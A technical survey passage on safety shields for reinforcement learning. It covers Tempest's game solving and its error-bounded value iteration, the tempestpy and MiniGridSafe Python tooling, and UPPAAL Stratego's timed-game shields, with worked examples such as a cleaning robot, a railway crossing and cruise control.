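Pranger and colleagues tested the first version of Tempest on warehouses with between 2 × 3 and 20 × 3 shelves. The smallest game had 5,184 states and the largest 186,624. Ten times as many rows of shelves gave 36 times as many states, mainly because the model tracks the positions of two robots at once. The safety shields used a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of 0.9. An optimal shield for the same warehouse penalized waiting, so a robot facing a blocked corridor would take a detour once the penalty grew too large.

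Tempest also computed a complete controller that carries packages from the entrances to the exits along short routes. PRISM-games stopped with an error on this task. After some remodeling, it could produce safe controllers comparable to the safety shield, but it took longer than Tempest.

The second experiment repeated earlier work by Avni and colleagues, whose optimal shield overrides traffic lights in the SUMO simulator. The model counts the cars waiting on each road up to a cut-off k, so a junction with four roads has (k + 1)⁴ combinations of queues, which is 1,296 for k = 5 and 14,641 for k = 10. Tempest was orders of magnitude faster than Avni and colleagues' program.

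These experiments measured how long Tempest took to compute its strategies. They did not include reinforcement learning or check the computed values against known answers.

### Wrong answers and how the 2026 version prevents them

In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) compared Tempest's answers with reference results for 13 game problems and found that Tempest was wrong on 6. In one case it returned 0.0003 when the correct answer was 0.481. If these values were crash probabilities, a shield with a limit of 0.1% would allow an action that leads to a crash almost half the time. PRISM-games also returned several wrong answers.

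Both tools used value iteration without an error bound, so they could stop far too early, as in the holding-pattern example in the previous section. The warehouse safety shields of 2021 did not have this problem because their horizon was fixed at 14 steps.

The upper values that expose such errors in MDPs can get stuck above the true values in games. In the drone game, all three undecided states (the crossing and the two corridors) start with an upper value of 1. In the north corridor, the rival can ram, for a value of 0.2, or send the delivery drone back to the crossing, which still has the value 1, so the corridor keeps the value 1. The south corridor keeps the value 1 for the same reason, and so does the crossing, which takes the smaller of the two corridor values. The upper values therefore never change, although the true risk at the crossing is 0.2.

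Blocking forever never causes a crash. To cause one, the rival must eventually leave the loop by ramming, so no state in the loop can be riskier than the rival's best exit from it. In *Value iteration for simple stochastic games*, Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022) lower the upper values accordingly and call this deflating.

Choosing the right loop is the difficult part. The best exit from the loop through the crossing and both corridors is ramming in the south, which has a value of 0.6. Lowering all three values to 0.6 is correct, but they then stay there. The delivery drone can avoid the south corridor, so the loop that matters for the crossing contains only the crossing and the north corridor. In an MDP, all states in an end component have the same value, so a program can merge them into one state. In this game, the states in the loop have different values, so merging them would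 give wrong results.

Eisentraut and colleagues use the lower values to find the right loops. For a shield, the protected player is the one who minimizes the crash probability, and each round works as follows:

1. Update the lower and upper values by ordinary value iteration.
2. For each state of the protected player, keep only the actions that look best according to the lower values.
3. Find the largest end components that remain.
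4. In each of them, reduce any upper value that exceeds the opponent's best exit.

The program stops when the upper and lower values differ by less than a chosen precision. For the drone game it needs two rounds:

| | Crossing | North corridor | South corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Round 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Round 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the first round, ramming gives the north corridor a lower value of 0.2 and the south corridor a lower value of 0.6. Only "north" therefore remains at the crossing, which leaves the loop between the crossing and the north corridor. The rival's best exit from this loop has a value of 0.2, so the upper values of both states fall to 0.2. In the second round, blocking in the south corridor leads to a state with an upper value of 0.2, so ramming becomes the rival's better option and the corridor's upper value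 falls to 0.6.

The lower values can point to the wrong end component in early rounds. This is harmless because the best exit gives a valid bound for every end component, and later rounds can pick a different one. States are not merged along the way because the current choice may be wrong. If two exits are equally good, the values may approach each other forever without showing which states belong together.

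Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues first published this method in a 2018 paper, also called *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*. Before then, the only way to get a guarantee from value iteration on general games was to run a number of iterations exponential in the size of the game and then round the result. Eisentraut and colleagues found that the extra work of computing the upper values is often negligible.

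Pranger and Könighofer built the method into Tempest in 2026. Their Python library uses it by default, so the calculated risks now hold against the worst behavior of the hostile coalition. The original algorithm stops as soon as the values for the initial state are close together. A shield needs every entry in its table to be reliable, so a tool has to apply the same test to all states.

Pranger and Könighofer describe the new algorithms only for safety properties, not for the long-run averages behind optimal shields. In 2023, *Stopping criteria for value iteration on stochastic games* extended error bounds to further objectives, and Meggendorfer and Weininger implemented this method for long-run averages in their tool PET. Their tests also suggest that a solver can offer guarantees and still be practical. On 54 problems that both tools solved within a minute, the older Tempest needed about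 40% of PET's time on average, but it timed out on 13 problems that PET solved, while PET timed out on only one that Tempest solved. However, PET cannot replace Tempest, because it outputs the value of the game and not a table of allowed actions.

### The limit on size

Tempest's shield queries still work only on explicit-state models, although Storm also supports models represented as decision diagrams. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add shield synthesis for these models.

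Explicit storage becomes a limitation once a model contains several moving objects. In a warehouse with 400 free cells, two robots have 160,000 combinations of positions, about as many as there were states in the largest game of the 2021 experiments. A third robot raises the number to 64 million and a fourth to 25.6 billion. PET can solve games with millions of states within a minute, so explicit storage can handle larger games than those of 2021, but not a fourth robot.

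## tempestpy: connecting Tempest to a training loop

Tempest writes its shields to a text table, which someone has to connect to the program that trains the agent. Pranger and Könighofer consider this one of two barriers that have kept shields out of most reinforcement learning research. Most of that research uses Python, while Tempest is a C++ program that people mainly run from the command line. The other barrier is that Tempest needs a model in the PRISM language, which many reinforcement learning researchers do not know. In June 2026 Pranger and Könighofer published tempestpy, a Python library for connecting shields to training programs, and MiniGridSafe, a set of small test environments that generate their own models.

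Previously, users had to compile Tempest, parse its table and write their own code to apply the shield in their learning framework. DES-Lab's *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the code for a research project that used Tempest, lists thirteen system packages to install before compiling the command-line program. TU Graz's *CACM Shielding Demonstrations* supplies a Docker image, a copy of a working installation, for the drone experiments described earlier. The image makes those experiments easy to repeat but is less useful for shielding a different environment.

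The tempestpy library is a fork of stormpy. Users still have to compile Tempest from source before installing the library, according to Pranger's code repository, *TempestPy*, but they no longer have to write the code that turns Tempest's output into restrictions on the agent.

### From a model file to a shield

Suppose a cleaning robot is learning to work in a room four meters square that contains an open staircase. The user has divided the floor into 8 × 8 cells and written a PRISM model, `room.prism`. Its variables x and y give the robot's cell, and the label "fallen" marks the cells of the staircase. A few lines of Python then compute a shield:

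```python
import stormpy.shielding as shielding

factory = shielding.ShieldFactory(
    model_path="room.prism",
    property_str='Pmin=? [ F<=15 "fallen" ]',
)
config = shielding.ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05)
shield = factory.compute(config)
```

The names here follow the repository. The example in Pranger and Könighofer's paper uses `model`, `property` and `build` instead, so code copied from the paper may need changes.

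The shield factory passes the model and the property to Tempest's algorithms and obtains the risk of every action in every state. The property covers 15 steps and the action takes one of them, so the risk formula from the section on Storm applies with V(s′) as the minimum probability of falling within the next 14 steps. This calculation can be slow, but it runs only once, before training. The threshold is used afterwards, when tempestpy classifies each action as safe or unsafe, so the same risks can be reused with any threshold.

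### Applying the shield at each step

Gymnasium is the standard Python interface between learning algorithms and environments. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes an environment as an object with a `reset` method that starts an episode and a `step` method that executes an action. The environment also declares the possible observations and actions. A wrapper encloses an environment and offers the same methods, so it can change what passes between the environment and the agent. tempestpy has one wrapper for pre-shields and one for post-shields. Unlike UPPAAL Stratego, which has learning built in, tempestpy relies on other libraries for learning, so users can keep most of their existing training code.

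At every step, the wrapper calls a translation function that maps the agent's observation to a model state. `PreShieldWrapper` looks up the allowed actions for that state and provides them as an action mask, a list with True for each allowed action and False for each blocked one. The learning algorithm has to apply the mask. Pranger and Könighofer used MaskablePPO, a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and rescales the others. If the policy gives north, south and east the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the shield blocks east, the agent chooses north with probability 0.6 and south with probability 0.4.

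Ordinary PPO has no input for the mask. Its updates also depend on the probability of each chosen action, so if a user only filtered its choices, it would use 0.3 as the probability of north when filtering had raised it to 0.6. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that deep Q-learning has to apply the mask both when choosing an action and when estimating the value of the next state from the best action there. Otherwise the agent may seek out a state because of an action that the shield will never let it take.

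According to Stable-Baselines3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO* documentation, MaskablePPO accepts only discrete actions such as "turn left", not continuous ones such as a steering angle. It also does not support recurrent networks, which give an agent a memory. The mask is optional after training, so a script that asks the trained policy for an action without passing the mask can get one that the shield would block. Users must also replace the standard evaluation function with a masked version, or they will be testing the agent without its shield.

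`PostShieldWrapper` works with any algorithm and replaces an action only if its risk exceeds the threshold. The user supplies a function that selects the replacement. It can return a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest, which changes the learned behavior least.

These replacements can bias learning. If the robot heads for the stairs and the wrapper sends it to a dirty spot instead, it may learn that heading for the stairs leads to reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this suits deep Q-learning better than PPO. Deep Q-learning can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose, while PPO assumes that its policy chose the actions it learns from.

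The bias does not always hurt performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared methods on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. Replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them, on average across five learning algorithms, and penalizing the agent for choosing them helped further. Masking may have been at a disadvantage on continuous actions, because the researchers had to devise their own simple method for it.

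### When no action meets the threshold

Pranger and Könighofer call a state dangerous if every action in it has a risk above the threshold. In these states, the pre-shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. If the robot has skidded to the edge of the stairs and its three actions have risks of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the first two.

The fallback lets training continue, but the threshold no longer limits the risk of each action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied shields without a fallback, which leave the agent stuck in such states. They proved the bound on total risk given in the section on Storm, assuming the agent never gets stuck. With tempestpy's fallback, the corresponding assumption is that the agent never enters a dangerous state.

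With a short horizon, a shield can let the agent enter a state where every action is unsafe. For example, a one-way chute might carry the robot one cell per step, whatever it does, and end in a fall after 20 steps. With a horizon of 15 steps, entering the chute has a risk of 0. Five steps later, every action has a risk of 1, and since all are equally bad, the fallback allows all of them. A shield based on a property without a step limit would have blocked the entrance.

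Another Gymnasium wrapper, MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*, limits the total risk instead of the risk of each action. The user sets a budget, such as a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The wrapper adds the remaining budget to the agent's observation and restricts the agent's choices to stay within it. The user still has to know the transition probabilities, but supplies them as arrays instead of a PRISM file. Unless the environment has discrete states, the user also has to write a translation function.

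### Writing the translation function

In tempestpy, the translation function is an ordinary Python function that returns a value for every variable in the PRISM model. The cleaning robot observes its position in meters and its battery level. Each cell is half a meter wide, so the function could be:

```python
def translate(obs):
    x_m, y_m, battery = obs
    return {
        "x": min(int(x_m / 0.5), 7),
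        "y": min(int(y_m / 0.5), 7),
    }
```

At position (2.30, 1.20), the divisions give 4.6 and 2.4, which `int` truncates to x = 4 and y = 2. The limit of 7 puts a robot exactly at the far wall into the last cell. The function ignores the battery because the battery does not affect whether the robot falls.

Suppose cell (5, 2) is part of the staircase, so the shield blocks "east" in cell (4, 2). The programmer may have swapped the two coordinates, which is easy to do when one library lists the column first and another lists the row first. The wrapper then looks up cell (2, 4), which is open floor, so it allows "east" and the robot falls down the stairs. Every risk in the table is correct, and checking the model or the solver again would not reveal the mistake, because neither involves the robot's observations.

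Rounding to the nearest whole number would cause a less obvious failure. The value 4.6 becomes 5, so the wrapper looks up cell (5, 2), which the model treats as a state where the robot has already fallen. If the model keeps a fallen robot where it is, every action there has a risk of 1, and the fallback allows them all. The robot is then unprotected beside the stairs, and the program gives no error message. Counting how often the fallback applies during training would help catch such mistakes.

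Even if the function always returns the right cell, the cell alone doesn't determine where a step ends. Positions 2.05 and 2.35 both have x = 4, but if the robot moves 0.2 meters per step, "east" takes it from 2.35 onto the stairs at 2.55 and from 2.05 only to 2.25, which is still in the same cell. A model in which "east" always stays in the cell would leave out the fall. Assigning a probability of 0.4, because 40% of the cell lies within reach of the stairs, would also be wrong, since the true probability is 1 near the edge and 0 elsewhere. A conservative model treats the crossing as an opponent's choice, which turns the MDP into a game.

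*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states the general condition for another kind of shield. Whenever the environment can move from one state to another, the model must allow the same move between the corresponding model states, or the shield guarantees nothing. For tempestpy, this condition is enough if the threshold is 0 and the property has no step limit. With a positive threshold, the transition probabilities should also be the same from every position in a cell. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield can be sound when the transition probabilities are unknown, but its proof also relies on cells of this kind.

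Many robots have to estimate their position from camera images, so the translation function contains a neural network that is sometimes wrong. Scarbro and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated robot that follows the center line of a taxiway. Their network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Failures were generally less likely than with a shield that used a single estimate. Raising the required probability to 99% or more produced larger sets, and the robot often got stuck because no action was safe in every state. The chosen probability applies to images like those used for calibration, but a robot under a shield may see different images because it may visit different places.

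*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates how often the network mistakes each state for another, with a margin of error for each rate. The shield combines these rates with the robot's past actions and observations. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the paper's largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

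### MiniGridSafe

Writing the model takes more skill than writing the translation function. In June 2025, half of TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 10* (2025) was to write a PRISM model by hand for a small grid with lava, slippery tiles and cliffs that a robot cannot climb back up. Two weeks later, *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) gave students an early version of the MiniGridSafe tools, which generated the model from a Python environment, so they only had to place the lava and choose the horizon and threshold. One task was to find settings that keep the robot out of the lava, and another to find settings so strict that the robot can never reach its goal.

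MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a library of simple two-dimensional worlds that, according to *Minigrid & Miniworld*, reinforcement learning researchers have adopted widely. MiniGrid has no random movement and no support for several interacting agents, so Pranger and Könighofer added three features:

- Slippery tiles can push the agent onto a neighboring tile, with probabilities that the user sets. A tile can also tilt, which makes slipping in one direction more likely.
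- With sticky actions, the agent sometimes repeats an action several times, as a robot with imprecise controls might.
- Other actors work through a list of tasks, such as going to a certain tile, moving at random for a number of steps or following the agent.

A call to `write_prism()` then produces the model, which is an MDP if the agent is alone and a stochastic game if there are adversaries. The file uses readable names for regions and movements, so a beginner can learn how such models work by comparing it with the grid. The user does not need to write a translation function because the environment and the model describe the same grid in the same terms. The guarantee then depends on the generator being correct, but many users share the generator and can find its errors, whereas each handwritten translation function has its own errors.

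### The slippery cliff and the adversary

Pranger and Könighofer tested the whole process on two of these grids. They trained shielded agents with MaskablePPO and unshielded ones with ordinary PPO, and averaged the results over five runs.

In the first grid, the agent must cross slippery tiles near lava. It slips north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into the lava gives a reward of -1. The property has no step limit, and the two shields used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

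The thresholds here keep the agent away from the lava. On a tile that is right beside lava and slopes toward it, the risk is about 0.1. One tile further away, the agent has to slip twice in a row, with a probability of about 0.01, and two tiles further away it has to slip three times in a row, with a probability of about 0.001. A threshold ten times stricter therefore keeps the agent roughly one tile further from the lava. The few falls are consistent with the guarantee, since both thresholds allow some risk at every step.

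A stricter shield can also reduce reward. In an earlier experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had a 5% chance of being blown off course in each cell. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between two buildings, and it learned faster and received more reward than a drone without a shield. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly all the way around, and its final reward was lower.

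In the second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The penalty was 1 for getting caught and 0.01 for each step. The threshold was 0, so the shield allowed only actions after which the adversary could never force a capture. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

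The adversary in this grid follows a fixed patrol route, but the model allows it to move as if it were hunting the agent. The shield therefore blocks more actions than the task requires, though the agent still had enough freedom to reach the goal. In a narrow corridor, such a shield might have blocked every route. How much shielding helps also depends on the task. In the drone experiment with a hostile second drone, even the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions.

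The experiments on these grids show that the whole software pipeline works and that a shield can help an agent learn when avoiding danger is the hard part. The conditions are also close to ideal for shielding. The model matches the environment because the software generates one from the other, so the experiments cannot show how much protection remains when the model is inaccurate or the translation function is faulty. Both experiments used pre-shields, so they do not measure the bias from replaced actions. They also do not test larger environments, which would be difficult with Tempest's explicit storage.

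Pranger and Könighofer plan to generate models for other libraries, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab. Its robots move through continuous space, so a generator would also have to divide their positions into cells and account for every move from one cell to another.

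## UPPAAL Stratego: shields for timed games

In the models described so far, the agent acts once per step, and the length of a step is not part of the model. Such models are a poor fit when safety depends on timing. Suppose a robot carries parts back and forth across a railway track. Whether it can safely set off depends on the time since the last train, which is a real number. UPPAAL Stratego can compute a shield for this problem exactly, without dividing time into steps.

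### A timed automaton for a railway crossing

The robot needs 3 to 4 minutes to cross, and trains pass 10 to 12 minutes apart. A timed automaton describes this with clocks, edges and locations, which here are Waiting, Crossing and Crash. Clock x measures the time since the robot last set off, and clock t measures the time since the last train. Both clocks run at the same speed, and an edge can reset them to zero.

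| Edge | Guard | Reset | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter: Waiting → Crossing | none | x = 0 | controller |
| leave: Crossing → Waiting | x >= 3 | none | environment |
| train: Waiting → Waiting | t >= 10 | t = 0 | environment |
| train: Crossing → Crash | t >= 10 | none | environment |

A guard is a condition that allows an edge to be taken but doesn't force anyone to take it. To force a move, the user limits how long the automaton may stay in a location. In Waiting the limit is `t<=12`, so the next train comes by minute 12 at the latest. In Crossing it is `x<=4 && t<=12`. UPPAAL users call such a limit an invariant, although it describes how the system behaves and is not a safety requirement.

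Users draw the automaton in a graphical editor. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, solid lines are controllable edges, which the controller chooses, and dashed lines are uncontrollable edges, which belong to the environment. Larger models consist of several automata that synchronize over channels, for example one for the robot and one for the trains. An edge labeled `pass!` in one automaton fires together with an edge labeled `pass?` in another. An edge can also split into weighted branches. Weights of 10 and 1 give probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11.

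### Solving the game with zones

UPPAAL Tiga groups the infinitely many clock values into zones so that it can run the elimination from the first section on them. A zone is a set of clock values defined by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them. UPPAAL stores each zone as a matrix with one row and one column for each clock, plus an extra row and column for the constant 0, so with two clocks it can describe infinitely many states with nine numbers.

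The crossing is small enough to solve by hand. The robot is in immediate danger if it is on the track when a train can arrive:

10 ≤ t ≤ 12 and x ≤ 4

The environment can also reach this zone by letting time pass. Both clocks advance together, so the difference t − x stays the same while it waits. The smallest difference in the danger zone is 10 − 4 = 6. A robot with t − x ≥ 6 may therefore still be on the track at minute 10, while a robot with a smaller difference will have left. The losing states in Crossing are:

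x ≤ 4, t ≤ 12 and t − x ≥ 6

The last step is to work backwards across the edge that leads there. "Enter" sets x to 0, so it leads to a losing state exactly when t ≥ 6. The robot can always stay in Waiting, so no state there is losing. The shield therefore allows "enter" only while t < 6 and always allows waiting. A robot that sets off at minute 5.9 is across by minute 9.9, but one that sets off at minute 6 could meet a train that arrives at minute 10.

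In a timed game, waiting is a choice like any other. If the waiting area also became dangerous at some point, the strategy would have to forbid further waiting while the robot still had time to get away.

Tiga solves the game while it builds the zones, using the algorithm that Cassez, David and colleagues presented in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (2005). The algorithm explores forward from the initial state and passes results backward as it finds them. It never examines unreachable combinations of clock values, and it can stop long before it has seen every state. Early stopping probably helps less with shields than with other problems, because a most permissive strategy needs an answer for every state that the allowed actions can lead to.

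### From a safe strategy to a cheap one

The safe strategy would let the robot wait forever. To get useful behavior as well, the user runs a sequence of queries. Suppose the model also has a clock `time` that never resets and a clock `idle` that runs only in Waiting. For an eight-hour shift, the queries could be:

```
strategy Safe = control: A[] !Robot.Crash
strategy SafeFast = minE(idle) [<=480] : <> time>=480 under Safe
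E[<=480; 1000] (max: idle) under SafeFast
Pr[<=480] (<> Robot.Crash) under SafeFast
```

The first query solves the timed game. `control:` means "find a strategy", `A[]` means "in every state of every possible run", and `!Robot.Crash` means that the automaton Robot is not in the location Crash. The resulting strategy, stored as Safe, is a pre-shield. Users can also write `A[ safe W goal ]` if safety matters only until the robot reaches a goal.

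The second query learns a strategy by simulation. `minE(idle)` minimizes the expected idle time, and `[<=480]` ends each simulated run after 480 minutes. The condition after the colon once described a goal, but UPPAAL's current documentation deprecates that use and recommends a condition that becomes true when the time limit expires. `under Safe` restricts the learning algorithm to the actions that the first strategy allows.

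The last two queries estimate performance. `E[<=480; 1000] (max: idle)` simulates 1,000 shifts and averages the highest value that `idle` reaches in each. `Pr` estimates the probability of a crash. Both results are statistical, as UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* stresses, so even a perfectly safe strategy gets a crash probability interval close to 0 rather than a proof of safety, which comes from the first query.

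The queries use different versions of the model. The full version, which David and colleagues call a stochastic priced timed game, has an environment that picks durations at random and costs that accumulate. The first query drops the costs and turns every random choice into a free choice by an opponent. Learning and simulation then use the full version. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) describes this combination of queries as a form of pre-shielding. Stratego offered it in 2015, two years before Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for learning agents in general.

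The learning algorithm cannot choose a delay, which can surprise users. After each event, it either acts at once or does nothing until the next event. This is harmless at the crossing, where the robot should set off as soon as a train has passed, but the controller could not learn to make the robot set off two minutes later. A reply in the UPPAAL discussion thread *Property is not satisfied in Learning Queries* recommends adding a scheduler that produces regular ticks, so that the controller can decide again at each tick.

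### A trip with a deadline

A worked example on UPPAAL's website shows how much longer the safe strategy takes. A traveler has to get from Aalborg to a nearby place called Sydney within 60 minutes. Cycling reliably takes 42 to 45 minutes. Driving takes 20 minutes in light traffic, but traffic is heavy with probability 1/11, and the trip can then take 140 minutes. The train is fairly fast, but the operator cancels it with probability 1/11, and the traveler then has to wait for another or go home and choose again.

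| Strategy | Average trip | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 minutes | about 97% |
| Safe only | 33 minutes | certain |
| Fast only | 15.4 minutes | about 94% |
| Fast within the safe strategy | 22.4 minutes | certain (estimate above 99%) |

The fast strategy usually takes the car. The safe strategy rules the car out because the trip could take 140 minutes, and would do so even if heavy traffic occurred only once in a million trips. Among the remaining options, the learning algorithm found the train to be best, with the bicycle as a fallback. The safe strategy alone is slow partly because the simulator picks at random among the actions that strategy allows.

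The example uses the query `control: A<> Kim.Sydney && time<=60` to request the safe strategy, where `A<>` means the condition eventually holds. The current documentation describes strategies for eventually reaching a goal as deterministic, with one action per state, which makes them useless as shields. A cautious user could instead write the deadline as a safety requirement with `control: A[] Kim.Sydney || time<=60`.

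### Cruise control

In the website's other main example, a car called Ego follows a car called Front and must keep the distance above 5. Ego chooses its acceleration once per second, and Front then chooses its own, possibly to cause a collision. If Ego drives at random, it gets too close within 100 seconds in about 85% of simulations.

The safe strategy prevents this whatever Front does. The smallest gap it permits grows with the square of the closing speed, much like a braking distance. But it lets Ego stay still or reverse, and the average distance after 100 seconds is 138. A second query minimizes the accumulated distance under the safe strategy, which reduces the average to 24.

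A scheduler generates the ticks, and its edges are dashed (uncontrollable) although no opponent controls them. Marius Mikučionis, one of the tool's developers, explains in *Uncontrollable edges in Uppaal Stratego* (Soltani, 2023) that these moves are periodic and that learning queries need not record uncontrollable edges as choices.

The real distance follows differential equations, which the game solver cannot handle, so the model also has an integer distance that it updates once per second from the average of the old and new relative speeds. The two distances agree at whole seconds, but not necessarily in between. If the real distance is shrinking at 2 units per second at the start of a second and growing at 2 at the end, the average is zero and the integer distance stays the same, but halfway through the second the real distance is half a unit smaller. The proof covers only the integer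 distance, so the user has to leave a margin for the moments between whole seconds.

### How the learning step divides the state space

A learning algorithm for timed systems has to estimate costs for infinitely many clock values. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (2019), Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues developed a method that divides the state space into regions during learning and estimates one cost per region and action. UPPAAL's documentation still refers to this method.

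The smallest example has a single clock x between 0 and 10, and the goal is to get it above 9. Action a resets the clock to 0 at no cost, while action b leaves it unchanged at a cost of 15. After either action, the clock advances to a random value between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per time unit. At x = 8, action b reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and action a with probability 1/10. At low values of x, b has too little advantage to justify its cost.

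At first each action has one region covering the whole state space. The tool simulates a run, then goes through it backward and updates the estimated cost Q of each action taken:

Q(region, action) ← (1 − w) · Q(region, action) + w · (cost of this step + lowest Q in the next state)

The weight w is 1 for the first sample and then falls to a fixed minimum, which was 1/2 in the experiments. With w = 1/2, if the old estimate is 40, the step costs 10 and the best estimate for the next state is 50, the new estimate is 1/2 × 40 + 1/2 × (10 + 50) = 50.

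For each region, the tool also keeps a candidate cut in every dimension, with the mean and variance of the costs on either side. When the two sides repeatedly differ by enough, it splits the region at that cut. The partition becomes fine where costs change and stays coarse elsewhere. In the clock example, the learned strategy resets the clock when x is at most 4.8, for an expected cost of about 48.2. The expected cost is 81.7 when choosing at random and 51.9 with a threshold of 7.

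Jaeger and colleagues call this version Q-learning. Their alternative, M-learning, estimates the probabilities and costs of moving between regions and calculates Q from them. They prove that the costs calculated from ever finer partitions approach the optimal cost if the number of steps is bounded and costs and probabilities vary continuously. They leave open whether the splits chosen during learning always lead to the optimal cost.

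Safety does not depend on this, as long as the safe strategy is still enforced. At the railway crossing, a learned region might run from minute 5 to minute 7 and favor "enter" throughout, but the shield still blocks "enter" from minute 6.

### The early experiments and what followed

The 2015 tool paper uses the newspaper readers from the first section, more as a demonstration than an experiment. David and colleagues computed a strategy that gets one reader to his plane within an hour, found that a second could not join him, minimized the time for a third, and estimated a probability of at least 0.9 that a fourth would finish.

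Jaeger and colleagues ran proper comparisons, with 50 repetitions of each. They gave Stratego's original learning methods some advantages, such as extra simulations for checking intermediate results. The table shows median costs after 10,000 training runs, where lower is better:

| Task | Original methods | Q-learning | M-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one ball bouncing | 160 | 40 | 39 |
| Keeping three balls bouncing | 9,283 | 128 | 250 |
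| Floor heating, first model | 310 | 278 | 267 |
| Highway with three other cars | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The new methods are clearly better with the balls and somewhat better with the heating, but the highway results are less clear. There, the original methods had a lower median cost than both new methods at every amount of training in the table. Their median cost did rise, from 0 after 100 runs to 13 after 1,000, and Jaeger and colleagues cite the highway as a case where the original methods drift away from the optimum. The experiments used no safe strategies, and collisions on the highway only added to the cost, so the results concern the learning step, not shielding.

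UPPAAL 5 combines model checking, timed games, simulation and learning in one tool, so Stratego is no longer a separate program for most purposes, and the developers plan to phase out its branch. UPPAAL's *Changelog* dates version 5.0.0 to June 2023. Two experimental builds extend the games. UPPAAL Coshy adds an approximate query for hybrid systems, which the next section covers. A build called TATL, dated July 2026, supports games with more than two players, each with its own edge color. A query such as `<< green >> [] safe` checks whether green can guarantee safety against all the other players, much like Tempest's coalitions but without probabilities. The documentation describes only a yes-or-no answer for these queries, so they do not replace `control:` for making shields.

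### What the exact safety step accepts

Zones work only if the timing conditions are simple. UPPAAL allows guards that compare a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with an integer, and edges can set clocks only to integers. The user can still express a limit of 3.5 minutes by counting in half minutes. UPPAAL does not allow conditions on the product of two clocks.

Clocks normally run at rate 1. DTU's *Stopwatches in UPPAAL* (2024) explains that a location can stop a clock by setting its rate to 0. This lets a clock such as `idle` measure waiting time. UPPAAL also accepts general differential equations as clock rates, but Brorholt notes that Tiga's approach to finding a safe strategy then becomes undecidable. Simulation and learning still work with these equations.

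Users can mark such quantities as hybrid clocks. The symbolic queries ignore hybrid clocks and floating-point variables, which lets users keep one model for everything but also makes mistakes easy. If a room's temperature is a hybrid clock, Stratego computes the safe strategy from a model without temperature. The user has to add a simpler stand-in, like the integer distance in the cruise-control example, and show that it is close enough to the real quantity.

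The safety step also omits probabilities, so the result corresponds to a shield with a risk threshold of 0. Stratego has no equivalent of the thresholds in Storm and Tempest.

### Getting a strategy out of UPPAAL

Learning normally happens inside the tool, with its own algorithms and simulator. This is a drawback for someone who wants to train a neural network on camera images, but it is convenient for someone who already has an UPPAAL model, because the agent and the shield then share states and actions and need no translation function.

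To use the shield elsewhere, the user can save it to a file with a query described in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries*:

```
saveStrategy("safe.json", Safe)
```

A matching `loadStrategy` query reads such a file back into UPPAAL. The command-line program, `verifyta`, can also print strategies as text. These files can be very large. In the Stack Overflow question *uppaal generate some strategy*, Satarupa reports one of about 417 megabytes; according to the reply, this is because a strategy refers to the entire state space. Jaeger and colleagues open-sourced their learning algorithms and a library for reading learned strategies.

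None of these routes provides a ready-made wrapper like tempestpy's for Gymnasium, so the user has to write the lookup. With a timed model, the wrapper also has to run its own copies of the model's clocks and reset them at the right events, because an agent's observation may show that the robot is waiting, but probably not how long ago the last train passed. The wrapper must also allow for the delay between a decision and the robot's movement. If the robot starts moving six seconds after the decision, an "enter" approved at minute 5.95 takes effect at minute 6.05, which is too late. Adding the delay to the model solves this.

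An export should include the safe strategy even if the user mainly wants the learned one, because the learned regions may extend beyond the safe zone.

Companies have used strategies from UPPAAL's tools in products, or come close to doing so. *UPPAAL-Tiga* (2007) describes a project with Skov, a maker of climate control systems for pig and poultry stables, that combined Tiga with the simulation software Simulink to generate production code. Another option is to leave the strategy in UPPAAL and call the program repeatedly from a script, writing the current state into the model each time and reading back the next action. This works better for heating systems, which can wait minutes for an answer, than for fast robots.

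UPPAAL can also import strategies. Brorholt computed shields with separate code and imported them as an external function, so that the tool's learning algorithms could train under them.

### Versions and license

As of late 2026, UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page offers 5.0.0 as the main version and 5.1.0-beta6 as a development snapshot. The latest Coshy build, from May 2026, and the TATL build are both based on 5.1.0-beta5. The last separate release of Tiga was in 2014.

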